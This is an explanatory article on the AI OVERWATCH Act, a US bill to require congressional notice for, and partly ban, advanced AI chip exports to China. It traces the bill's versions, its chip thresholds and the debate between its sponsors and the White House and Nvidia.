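# The AI OVERWATCH Act: Brian Mast's bill on AI chip exports and the White House's opposition

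## How chip exports to China set Congress against the White House

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) is a bill in the United States Congress on the sale of advanced artificial intelligence chips to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. The bill would require the government to notify Congress before it licenses such sales, and versions since January 2026 would also forbid sales of the most powerful chips. Nvidia, the American company whose chips are chiefly at issue, opposed the bill, as did David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. By early December 2026, leaders of both chambers had still agreed to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (the NDAA, or defence bill), the annual law that sets American defence policy.

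The Republican administration resisted a bill that members of its own party wrote. The dispute goes back to the administration's 2025 decisions about which chips Chinese companies may buy.

### Chips and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. They suit AI because a modern AI model is an enormous collection of numbers that a computer must repeatedly multiply and add.

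Developers need the chips both to train AI models and to run them, which is called inference. In training, the computer processes a vast amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's numbers slightly at each step to improve its outputs. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them in data centres and run them together for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model responds to users. Each response requires new calculations, so inference also needs many chips when many users send requests at once.

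The number of chips in a country roughly limits how much AI its companies can build and run. American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, lead in designing the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make the machines that chip factories depend on. China has its own designers, such as Huawei, but their products trail Nvidia's. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) writes that China's problem is quantity as much as quality, because its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI."

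American officials can act on that bottleneck through export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, which set technical thresholds for chips. A company that wants to send China a chip above those thresholds must apply to BIS for an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. BIS can open a market by changing its review policy from a "presumption of denial", which the applicant has to overcome, to "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each sale on its facts without that presumption.

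BIS can make such a change without a vote in Congress, so the dispute is partly constitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Over decades, Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive, now mainly through the Export Control Reform Act, on the view that officials can judge particular shipments better than legislators can. This arrangement caused little friction over chips while the two branches wanted roughly the same thing. From Trump's first term through Biden's, members of both parties agreed on keeping the best American chips out of China.

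### From the H20 ban to the January 2026 rule

That agreement broke down over the H20, a fairly modest chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to perform just below the export limits then in force. When Trump returned to office, there was already a debate about whether to close that gap. In April 2025 his administration announced that it would ban H20 sales, but that summer it reversed the decision and allowed them.

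The Chinese government directed companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and hold out for better chips. If so, the tactic worked, because in December 2025 the US administration said it would permit sales of Nvidia's far stronger H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Only Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, remained off-limits. Under the new policy, the US Treasury would collect 25% on the chips bound for China. Khawam describes this charge as a tariff, and critics have questioned its legality.

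Sacks justified the exports by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give the United States leverage, than for a ban to push Chinese customers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The way the administration handled the controls immediately alarmed opponents. Previous administrations had treated national security controls as non-negotiable, but this one had banned a chip, allowed its export and then allowed the export of a stronger one, all within nine months and during trade talks with Beijing.

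In January 2026 BIS turned the decision into a regulation, which moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with two main conditions. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its Chinese buyer properly vets its own customers to keep the Chinese military from getting access to the chips. Shipments of any chip to China also may not exceed 50% of that chip's sales in the United States.

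By Khawam's figures, the cap would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, roughly double what forecasters expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Because the cap is a ratio, the allowance rises with American demand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions as strict, telling Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them. Critics doubted that anyone could enforce the customer checks once the chips were inside China.

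The trade never flowed freely. After the December announcement, Beijing summoned technology companies to emergency meetings and told them to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. American licensing terms also held up shipments. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by November 2026 and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. By the time the bill neared a final vote, the sales that had provoked it had stopped, though they were still permitted.

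### A precedent that failed, and a bill that passed committee

Members of Congress had tried to restrict chip exports before the H200 decision. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted in 2025, would have required chipmakers to fill their outstanding American orders before exporting to China or another adversary. It would also have barred them from offering foreign customers a better price. The Senate adopted the measure that October in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

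Congressional leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The House and the Senate each write a defence bill, and their leaders then negotiate a single text for both chambers to pass. During those negotiations, they can drop a provision without a public vote, even if one chamber has approved it. A year later, Banks and his allies also sought to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act through the defence bill.

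Mast's bill, introduced in December 2025, the month of the H200 announcement, took a different approach from Banks's. It is modeled on the arms sales law, which has required the executive branch to notify Congress of major deals since 1976 and gives Congress a fixed period to object. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting "present" instead of for or against. The bill could then go to the full House for a vote.

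The sponsors were mostly senior Republicans. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), lists 15 cosponsors, including John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, and Rick Crawford, chair of the intelligence committee. It also presents the bill as writing into law the security requirements of the H200 rule that BIS had just published. This understates the bill's reach, because on Khawam's reading the text the committee approved would have cancelled every licence already issued for such exports, including any under the January 2026 rule, and temporarily frozen new ones.

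The White House, too, saw the bill as a challenge rather than a friendly codification. When a social media user called it an assault on the president's authority, Sacks reposted the remark and added, "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers had attacked the bill in very similar language in the days before the committee met. The opposition changed few votes in the committee.

### Into the defence bill

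Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a Democrat with whom he agrees on little else. According to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, the other original cosponsors were the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto and the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. The bill retains some of the GAIN AI Act. In a release of 14 July, Senator Jim Banks (2026) said it would require the Commerce Department to certify, before approving licences for less advanced AI chips, that the exports will not undermine supply in the United States.

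By then the defence bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 was taking shape, and it offered the AI OVERWATCH Act a better chance of passing than a separate vote. Congress treats the NDAA as a law it must pass, and a president who dislikes one part cannot veto that part alone. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the manager's amendment to the Senate bill, a package of additions from the senators in charge of it, would include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills. To prevent smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips after export. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment bound for China.

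According to the item, much about the Senate bill remained unsettled. Officials in Beijing denounced the move within two days as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The House meanwhile passed its own defence bill, which authorised a record $1.15 trillion in military spending. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026), published on 23 July, reports a vote of 216 to 212, largely on party lines. The Senate moved more slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, still compared the bill passed by the full House with a Senate Armed Services Committee text.

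Diplomacy kept chip exports in the news through the autumn. When Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, Warren, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, held a news conference about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing the president over his dealings with Xi. The three chip bills were in line for consideration but could still lose their place, and the GAIN AI Act had been in a similar position a year earlier.

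### The Nvidia affair and the December agreement

The politics shifted in November 2026, when news reports said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for the Chinese government. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) notes that he disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Beijing has also denied it. The story mattered for export policy because Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips.

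Lawmakers and advocates quickly predicted that Congress would now be more likely to legislate, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). On 12 November, with Huang out of his post, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, carried the remark and also cited a Senate aide who said Republicans were keen to put new chip restrictions into the defence bill. By then lawmakers were also pushing a fourth measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia-powered data centres abroad.

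The scandal only partly explains the result. The three bills, which had cosponsors from both parties, had been moving toward inclusion in the Senate's defence bill since July. The scandal weakened the people best placed to get the bills removed. Nvidia was without its chief executive for 11 days and lost much of its goodwill in Congress. Lutnick came under attack over his department's oversight of Nvidia's exports. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

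The administration's stated view had not changed. On 21 November, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from a trip to Asia with Trump, had said in an interview that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed." Bessent had some basis for the second remark, since the Commerce Department had approved a rule that month as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters of chips large enough to train advanced models. But the history of the H20 had shown that an administration can withdraw a rule as easily as it can issue one, and the bill's supporters wanted limits that would not depend on who was negotiating with Beijing.

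Huang returned to the company with Trump's help, then went to Washington to answer questions. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the China select committee on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. At the second session, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

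On 3 December, shortly before that hearing opened, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to let the three bills into the defence package. His decision was more consequential than the hearing because his committee handles export controls in the Senate and his was the last approval outstanding, House and Senate leaders having already agreed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as the first time he had signalled support.

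*الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية), cites people familiar with the talks as saying that negotiators had made only slight changes to the bills and expected to release the defence package that week. The chip measures had survived the merging of the House and Senate texts, the stage at which the White House normally presses for last changes and at which the GAIN AI Act failed.

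Trump's own position is less clear. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, he has repeatedly backed keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the more powerful Vera Rubin chips it now sells, away from Chinese buyers. The bill would put that existing policy into law. Faisal's account of the December agreement includes no statement from Trump on whether he would accept a role for Congress in decisions about weaker chips such as the H200. Because the measures are now part of the defence bill, he could not reject them without rejecting the rest of it.

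At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 5 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to act, arguing that Thursday's hearing had shown the need to pass the legislation "now". He also cited a survey released for the forum. Prokerala reports that 57% of respondents supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The defence bill still had to pass both chambers in its final form and go to Trump for signature.

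## What the bill would do, version by version

Negotiators put a measure into the defence bill that differs in several ways from the one Mast introduced a year earlier, but they had not published its text by 4 December. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the version Banks introduced in April, sets out the whole system in detail and sorts data-centre AI chips into two groups, covered and restricted. BIS could still license a covered chip, such as the H200, for a buyer in a country of concern, but only after notifying Congress. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a restricted chip, such as a Blackwell.

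### One H200 application, step by step

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s and Nvidia applies to BIS for an export licence. The bill would require a licence for any buyer that is in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one. Nvidia would therefore need the same licence if the chips were going to the company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS could not avoid the process by issuing a general licence, which lets exporters ship without applying each time.

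BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving the order. The wait would be 60 days for a notice sent between 10 July and 7 September, which includes the summer recess. The notice would have to give the number of chips and their technical parameters, the end user and every licence condition. It would also have to assess how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, including global market share. The Director of National Intelligence could attach a different assessment.

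BIS must then certify four things and hand over the analysis behind each.

The first certification concerns the buyer's ties to the state. BIS must certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It must also certify that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. The requirement covers past conduct, which a licence condition cannot change. A cloud provider that once rented servers to a police bureau has arguably supported surveillance already. Tencent would have a more obvious problem because, as Khawam notes, the Defense Department identifies it as a "Chinese Military Company".

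The text also requires BIS to explain how the licence conditions deal with the threats that arise when a buyer's country requires companies to assist its security services or practises military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. Those threats are hard to address by contract, because a Chinese customer must still obey Chinese law whatever it promises Nvidia.

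The second certification requires that the sale not harm the American defence industrial base, including the supply to American buyers of covered chips and major components such as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI processor. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. If American firms are already waiting for chips, BIS would struggle to certify that exporting 10,000 more would not affect them.

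The third is the hardest to satisfy if read literally. BIS must certify that the licence will not adversely affect the US advantage over China in total installed computing power. Suppose the United States had 100 units and China had 20. Selling China one more would cut the US lead from 80 to 79, and the ratio from 5 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1. Any sale that adds to China's total reduces the US advantage at least slightly. BIS could answer that only a substantial effect counts, since the text does not define "adversely impact". It could also argue that the buyer would otherwise have installed an equal amount of Huawei hardware, but that is hard to defend when China's factories cannot meet demand.

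The fourth certification is a general one that the licence will not harm national security.

Taken literally, these conditions would exclude nearly every large Chinese buyer. But the officials who want to approve a sale would also write the certifications, and the committees could not reject one. The Senate text assigns no one else to check them. An administration determined to sell could interpret the conditions loosely and sign the certifications. It would still have to give Congress its reasoning, and members could compare it with what the intelligence agencies know about the buyer.

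### Which chips fall into which group

The main threshold is based on total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800.

A chip is covered if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Less powerful chips are also covered if they have a high performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The required density is 1.6 for a chip whose total processing performance reaches 2,400, and 3.2 for one that reaches 1,600. Without a density test, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each fell below the main threshold, and customers could link them into a system as powerful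 as one built from covered chips.

A chip is also covered if it moves data fast enough, whatever its processing power. The thresholds are 1,400 gigabytes per second to and from memory, 1,100 to and from other chips, or 1,700 for the two combined. Memory speed matters especially for inference, when a chip may spend more time fetching a model's numbers than doing arithmetic with them. The definition also includes anything already classified under the export rules' categories for advanced AI chips, and close equivalents. It excludes ordinary central processing units and products not designed or marketed for data centres.

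A covered chip is restricted if its total processing performance is at least 21,000, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. Under a separate rule, a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted if it meets any of the three lower processing tests. Memory and interconnect speed do not count under this rule.

The table applies these tests to four real chips, using rounded figures from the manufacturers' specifications, and to one hypothetical chip.

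| Chip | Total processing performance | What decides its status | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | Memory speed of about 4,000 gigabytes per second | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Above 4,800 but below 21,000 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Above 4,800 but below 21,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Above 21,000 | Restricted |
| Hypothetical chip for China, first sold in 2027 | 5,600 | Above 4,800 and marketed after the cut-off date | Restricted |

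The H20 narrowly misses every processing test. Its total of 2,370 is just short of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold for weaker chips. Khawam writes that the memory test "may" still cover it, and Nvidia's figures support that, since the H20's memory is nearly three times as fast as the threshold. At the upper end, the MI325X is within 1% of the restricted line, and the H200's density of about 19 is also just below the limit. The restricted group therefore starts just above the chips that the administration approved for sale in December 2025.

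Under the date rule, BIS could license the H200 but would have to refuse the hypothetical chip in the last row, which has about a third of the H200's processing power. Khawam reads the rule as meant to stop companies from designing new products to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Khawam's conclusion that future chips cannot be designed around the rules is slightly too strong, because a new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would still meet none of the three processing tests. It would be covered because of its memory speed, but BIS could license it after notifying Congress.

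### Cancelled licences, a freeze and a strategy

Like the committee text, the Senate text would cancel existing licences for covered chips on the day it became law. Nvidia would have to apply again for any chips it had not yet shipped.

BIS would have to deny each new application within one business day until 14 days after Congress received an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" from the Commerce Secretary. It would then have to give 30 days' notice of any licence, so the first H200 sale could not go ahead until at least 44 days after the strategy arrived.

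The strategy must set out a government-wide plan for winning the AI race, assess how exports affect Chinese military and surveillance capabilities, and estimate Chinese chip production for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. It must also determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Sacks's case for the exports depends partly on the answer, which the administration would have to give in writing before it could resume sales.

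The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted no sales could keep the freeze in place by never submitting it. An administration that wanted to sell H200s would have good reason to finish it quickly.

Submitting the strategy would also bar BIS from changing the numerical thresholds for 24 months. If Congress received the strategy in March 2027, for example, the thresholds would stay fixed until March 2029, two months after Trump's term ends. After that, BIS could change them only if the change would not harm national security and a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, the interagency body for licensing decisions, approved it. Officials would also have to consult the two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy at least 30 days before the change took effect.

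### Easier exports for trusted American companies

One part of the bill would loosen controls. American companies that qualified as a "trusted United States person" could send AI chips to many foreign countries without the licences that current rules require, if they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the hardware. Khawam's examples of providers that might qualify are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the effect as exporting AI capability as a service while the processors remain under American control. Because the bill defines restricted chips as a type of covered chip, the exemption would extend to Blackwells.

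It would not extend to Hong Kong, Macau or any country on the export rules' list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China. BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the standards. A trusted company would have to secure its sites and networks, vet its customers and undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance. It could not place more than half of its computing power abroad, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. BIS would also have to consider extending the scheme to some allied countries.

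The April text is much weaker on rented computing power. A Chinese company that rents time on an American firm's chips in Malaysia does not import anything, so the notice requirement does not apply. The required security standards and customer checks might prevent some of these rentals, but they would apply only to companies that sought trusted status.

### How Congress could stop a sale

Under Mast's original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), BIS could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days of receiving the certification. Mast took this procedure from the arms sales law.

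Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president. A president whose administration had proposed the sale would presumably veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The deadline makes this harder still. Mast's text requires Congress to have "enacted" the resolution within 30 days, and that includes the ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives the president to sign or veto it. An override on day 35 could still make the resolution law, but the licence might already have been issued and the chips shipped.

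Mast's text included "fast track" rules that made it easier to get a vote on the resolution. In the Senate, the resolution would follow the special procedure of a 1976 arms export law, which limits floor debate and lets senators force a resolution out of a committee that has held it for ten days. In the House, a motion to take up the resolution would have priority over most other business, but only after the responsible committee had approved the resolution.

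Banks's April text has no joint resolution clause. Congress would still receive the notice and could still pass a law against the sale, but nothing would guarantee a vote. The Senate majority leader could decline to schedule one, and ending debate would normally take 60 votes. The loss matters most to members who do not control the agenda, who could still hold hearings and news conferences but could not force a vote. With a fast track, a small group of senators can make every colleague go on record about a particular sale, and an administration may drop a sale to avoid that vote even if it expects to win.

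In June 2026 Mast tried to restore part of the mechanism by offering an amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment largely follows the April Senate text but adds a joint resolution clause, again without the fast track. The only licensing details a resolution could mention are the type and quantity of chips and the end user, presumably to protect commercial information. The deadlines do not quite match in summer, when BIS would have to wait 60 days before approving a licence but a resolution would block that licence only if Congress enacted it within the first 30.

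BIS would have to deny licences for restricted chips, and no vote in Congress would be needed. The president could not waive this ban in an emergency, although the arms sales law lets the president waive its review period in one.

### From Mast's first text to the defence bill

| Version | Most powerful chips | How Congress could stop other sales | Other distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, December 2025 | No ban; BIS could license them after notice | Joint resolution within 30 days, with a fast track | Thresholds fixed for 18 months after a strategy |
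| Committee text, January 2026 | BIS must deny all licences | Joint resolution during a 30-day review, or 60 days in summer | Thresholds fixed for 24 months after a strategy |
| Senate text, April 2026 | BIS must deny all licences | Ordinary legislation only, after 30 or 60 days' notice | Thresholds fixed for 24 months after a strategy |
| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Sales of Blackwell-class chips barred for at least 18 months | A 30-day window to block licences | Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |

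Mast's first version was milder than later ones in some ways and stricter in others. It had no restricted group, so BIS could have licensed even a Blackwell chip after notifying Congress, and it did not require the general certification on national security. But BIS would have had to certify that there were enough major components to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers, a standard that the April text dropped. The countries of concern included Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, an entry that later versions replaced with a power for the Secretary of State to add other countries from the arms-embargo list. Like the later versions, the first would have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones.

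The committee made the largest change in January 2026, when it added the ban on the most powerful chips. Khawam's account of the committee text matches the April Senate text on the two groups, the freeze and the 24-month lock. It also includes a joint resolution, but Khawam does not say whether the fast track remained.

By July, when the measure entered the Senate's defence bill, Banks had agreed to softer terms. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the ban as an 18-month extension of Trump's own policy, whereas the April text had set no end date. The certifications it lists are also narrower. Besides the certification on American supply, BIS would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips will not divert the world's chip factories from American orders, break existing rules on end users and end uses, or give unauthorised parties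 remote access. The list omits the American lead in installed computing power and the buyer's past help to the Chinese state. A large Chinese company could comply with existing rules far more easily than it could show that it had never assisted the police or the army. If the final law keeps only the July list, buyers that the April wording would almost certainly have excluded could realistically get an H200 licence.

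According to Faisal, the December version keeps the time limit, barring Blackwell-class sales for "at least 18 months". It gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, restoring some form of the review that Banks's April text had reduced to a notice. It also includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, a gap the April text had left largely open.

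Much of the bill's effect depends on details that were not yet public. If the 30-day window had no fast-track procedure, congressional leaders could let it pass without a vote. Cancelling existing licences would have little immediate effect on Nvidia, which had already stopped selling licensed H200s, but a freeze could delay any attempt to resume sales. If the 18-month ban began when the president signed the bill in late December 2026, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term does. His administration could then decide whether to license Blackwell sales to China, unless the final text provided for an extension or Congress passed another law.

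## The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters and opponents of the bill both say they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. The administration also agrees with the sponsors that China should not buy Nvidia's best current chips. The two sides mainly disagree about the H200 and other chips below that level. The sponsors want to keep these chips scarce in China, while Sacks and Nvidia want American companies to sell them there. The two sides also disagree about whether Congress should have a say in individual sales.

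### Chips as weapons

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said that Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales." According to the release, Congress should review any technology that can shift military power.

The committee points to military uses for the H200, including command and control, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. The chip is less obviously a weapon than a missile, since a company could also use it to run a shopping assistant or search surveillance footage for faces. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill, calls AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports."

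In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted Mast as saying that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", which he accused of spying on the United States. If he is right, selling chips to a large Chinese cloud company is much like selling them to the Chinese army, even if the company says it wants them for civilian work.

The comparison with arms sales also supports an argument for openness. Khawam writes that notifying Congress publicizes decisions that officials might otherwise make in private, which gives journalists and voters a chance to object. In arms sales, though, most of the useful scrutiny happens before the formal notice. The State Department confidentially tells the committees about a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally holds back that notice if a committee's chair or senior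 minority member objects. This gives a few members more practical influence than the joint resolution does. But this is only a custom, and the Commerce Department would not have to follow it for chips.

### Keeping China short of computing power

Pottinger makes a broader argument that would apply even to a Chinese buyer with no military ties. He told Mast's committee on 14 January that AI will determine who leads in virtually every other technology, military and commercial. If a lack of chips is China's main bottleneck, as he believes, American sales would ease it.

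Pottinger cited Chinese scientists in support. At a summit at Tsinghua University that month, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. FDD Action likewise argues that Chinese founders see computing power as a tighter limit than money or engineers. It cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

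Rick Crawford, the House intelligence chair, says that the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete". The bill would still let BIS license covered chips. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and ban exports of all AI chips to China. He argues that no policy of selling them can be both enforceable and safe.

Warren's reasons are partly economic. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), she predicts that if America exports its technology, "China uses it, copies it, and puts us out of business." Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic cosponsor, also warns that America would lose its lead by shipping chips to China. Both expect sales to help China's own industry catch up, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's prediction. Banks emphasises defence more and describes an arms race whose winner "will determine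 the future of global military superiority".

Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, also treats the American lead as something companies could sell off. When he endorsed the bill, he warned against repeating "the past generation's mistakes" for short-term profit.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. His arguments are for chip restrictions in general and go beyond what the bill would do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it competes with Chinese AI developers that would benefit from American hardware. Nvidia has the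 opposite interest because it earns money from the sales.

### Whose policy is it?

The sponsors present the bill as support for Trump. The Senate Banking Committee release says it "codifies into law President Trump's prohibition" on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries. The release also links the easier exports for trusted American companies to the White House's AI plan, which calls for exporting American AI to allies. Senator Jim Banks said in July that the bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy", according to his office.

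This description fits the ban on restricted chips well, because the administration already refuses to let China buy Blackwells, but it fits the rules for covered chips poorly, because they would obstruct the H200 sales that Trump approved. Mast was more open about this when he argued with Sacks on X in January. He wrote that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite."

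Presenting the bill as Trump's own policy also let Republicans vote for it without appearing to oppose the president, and it put the blame for the H200 decision on his advisers.

### Keeping China on American chips

Sacks and Nvidia start from the assumption that Chinese companies will build AI whether or not America sells them chips. If those companies buy from Nvidia and AMD, American companies earn the revenue and the US Treasury collects its 25%. Chinese developers also come to depend on a supply that Washington could later cut off, because they write their software for American chips and moving it to Huawei's takes time and money.

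If Washington bans the sales, Chinese developers have to order from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Those companies can spend the revenue on better chips, and their customers help them find faults and improve their software. On this view, strict controls leave China short of chips for a few years but make its chipmakers stronger competitors. Opponents of the bill can cite a forecast from the research firm Bernstein that Huawei will have about half of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

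Huang has argued along these lines for years. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his complaint on a 2025 earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry." He said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad." He also worries that Huawei could grow large in a protected home market and then offer its chips to the rest of the world. In remarks prepared for House members on 1 December 2026, he wrote that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China."

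Huang also said, before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, that limiting the performance of chips for Chinese buyers would push them away without slowing China down, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. This is a fairly strong objection to the bill's date rule, which would keep most newer chips out of China. Huawei's chips would keep improving while the American chips available in China stayed much the same. Chinese buyers would then have less reason every year to choose Nvidia, and Washington would lose the leverage that Sacks wants to keep.

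Mills calls the argument plausible but points out that Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommends. If Chinese dependence on American chips did give Washington power over Chinese AI, as Sacks argues, that would be a reason to sell the chips whether or not Nvidia profited.

### The president's authority

Opponents also object that the bill would take foreign policy away from the president. The X post that Sacks endorsed with "Correct" called it an attack on Trump's authority and on his ability to position the United States against China. Chips have been part of the trade talks with Beijing, and the practical argument is that a president who can grant or refuse licences has something to offer. He would have less to offer if he had to wait 30 days and defend each sale to two committees, and he could not offer restricted chips because the bill allows no waiver.

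Some critics argue that the bill unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's powers over foreign affairs. Khawam thinks this argument is weak, since presidents control exports under authority that Congress delegated to them. Congress has also taken back some of that authority before. In the defence bill for fiscal year 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology reaching China.

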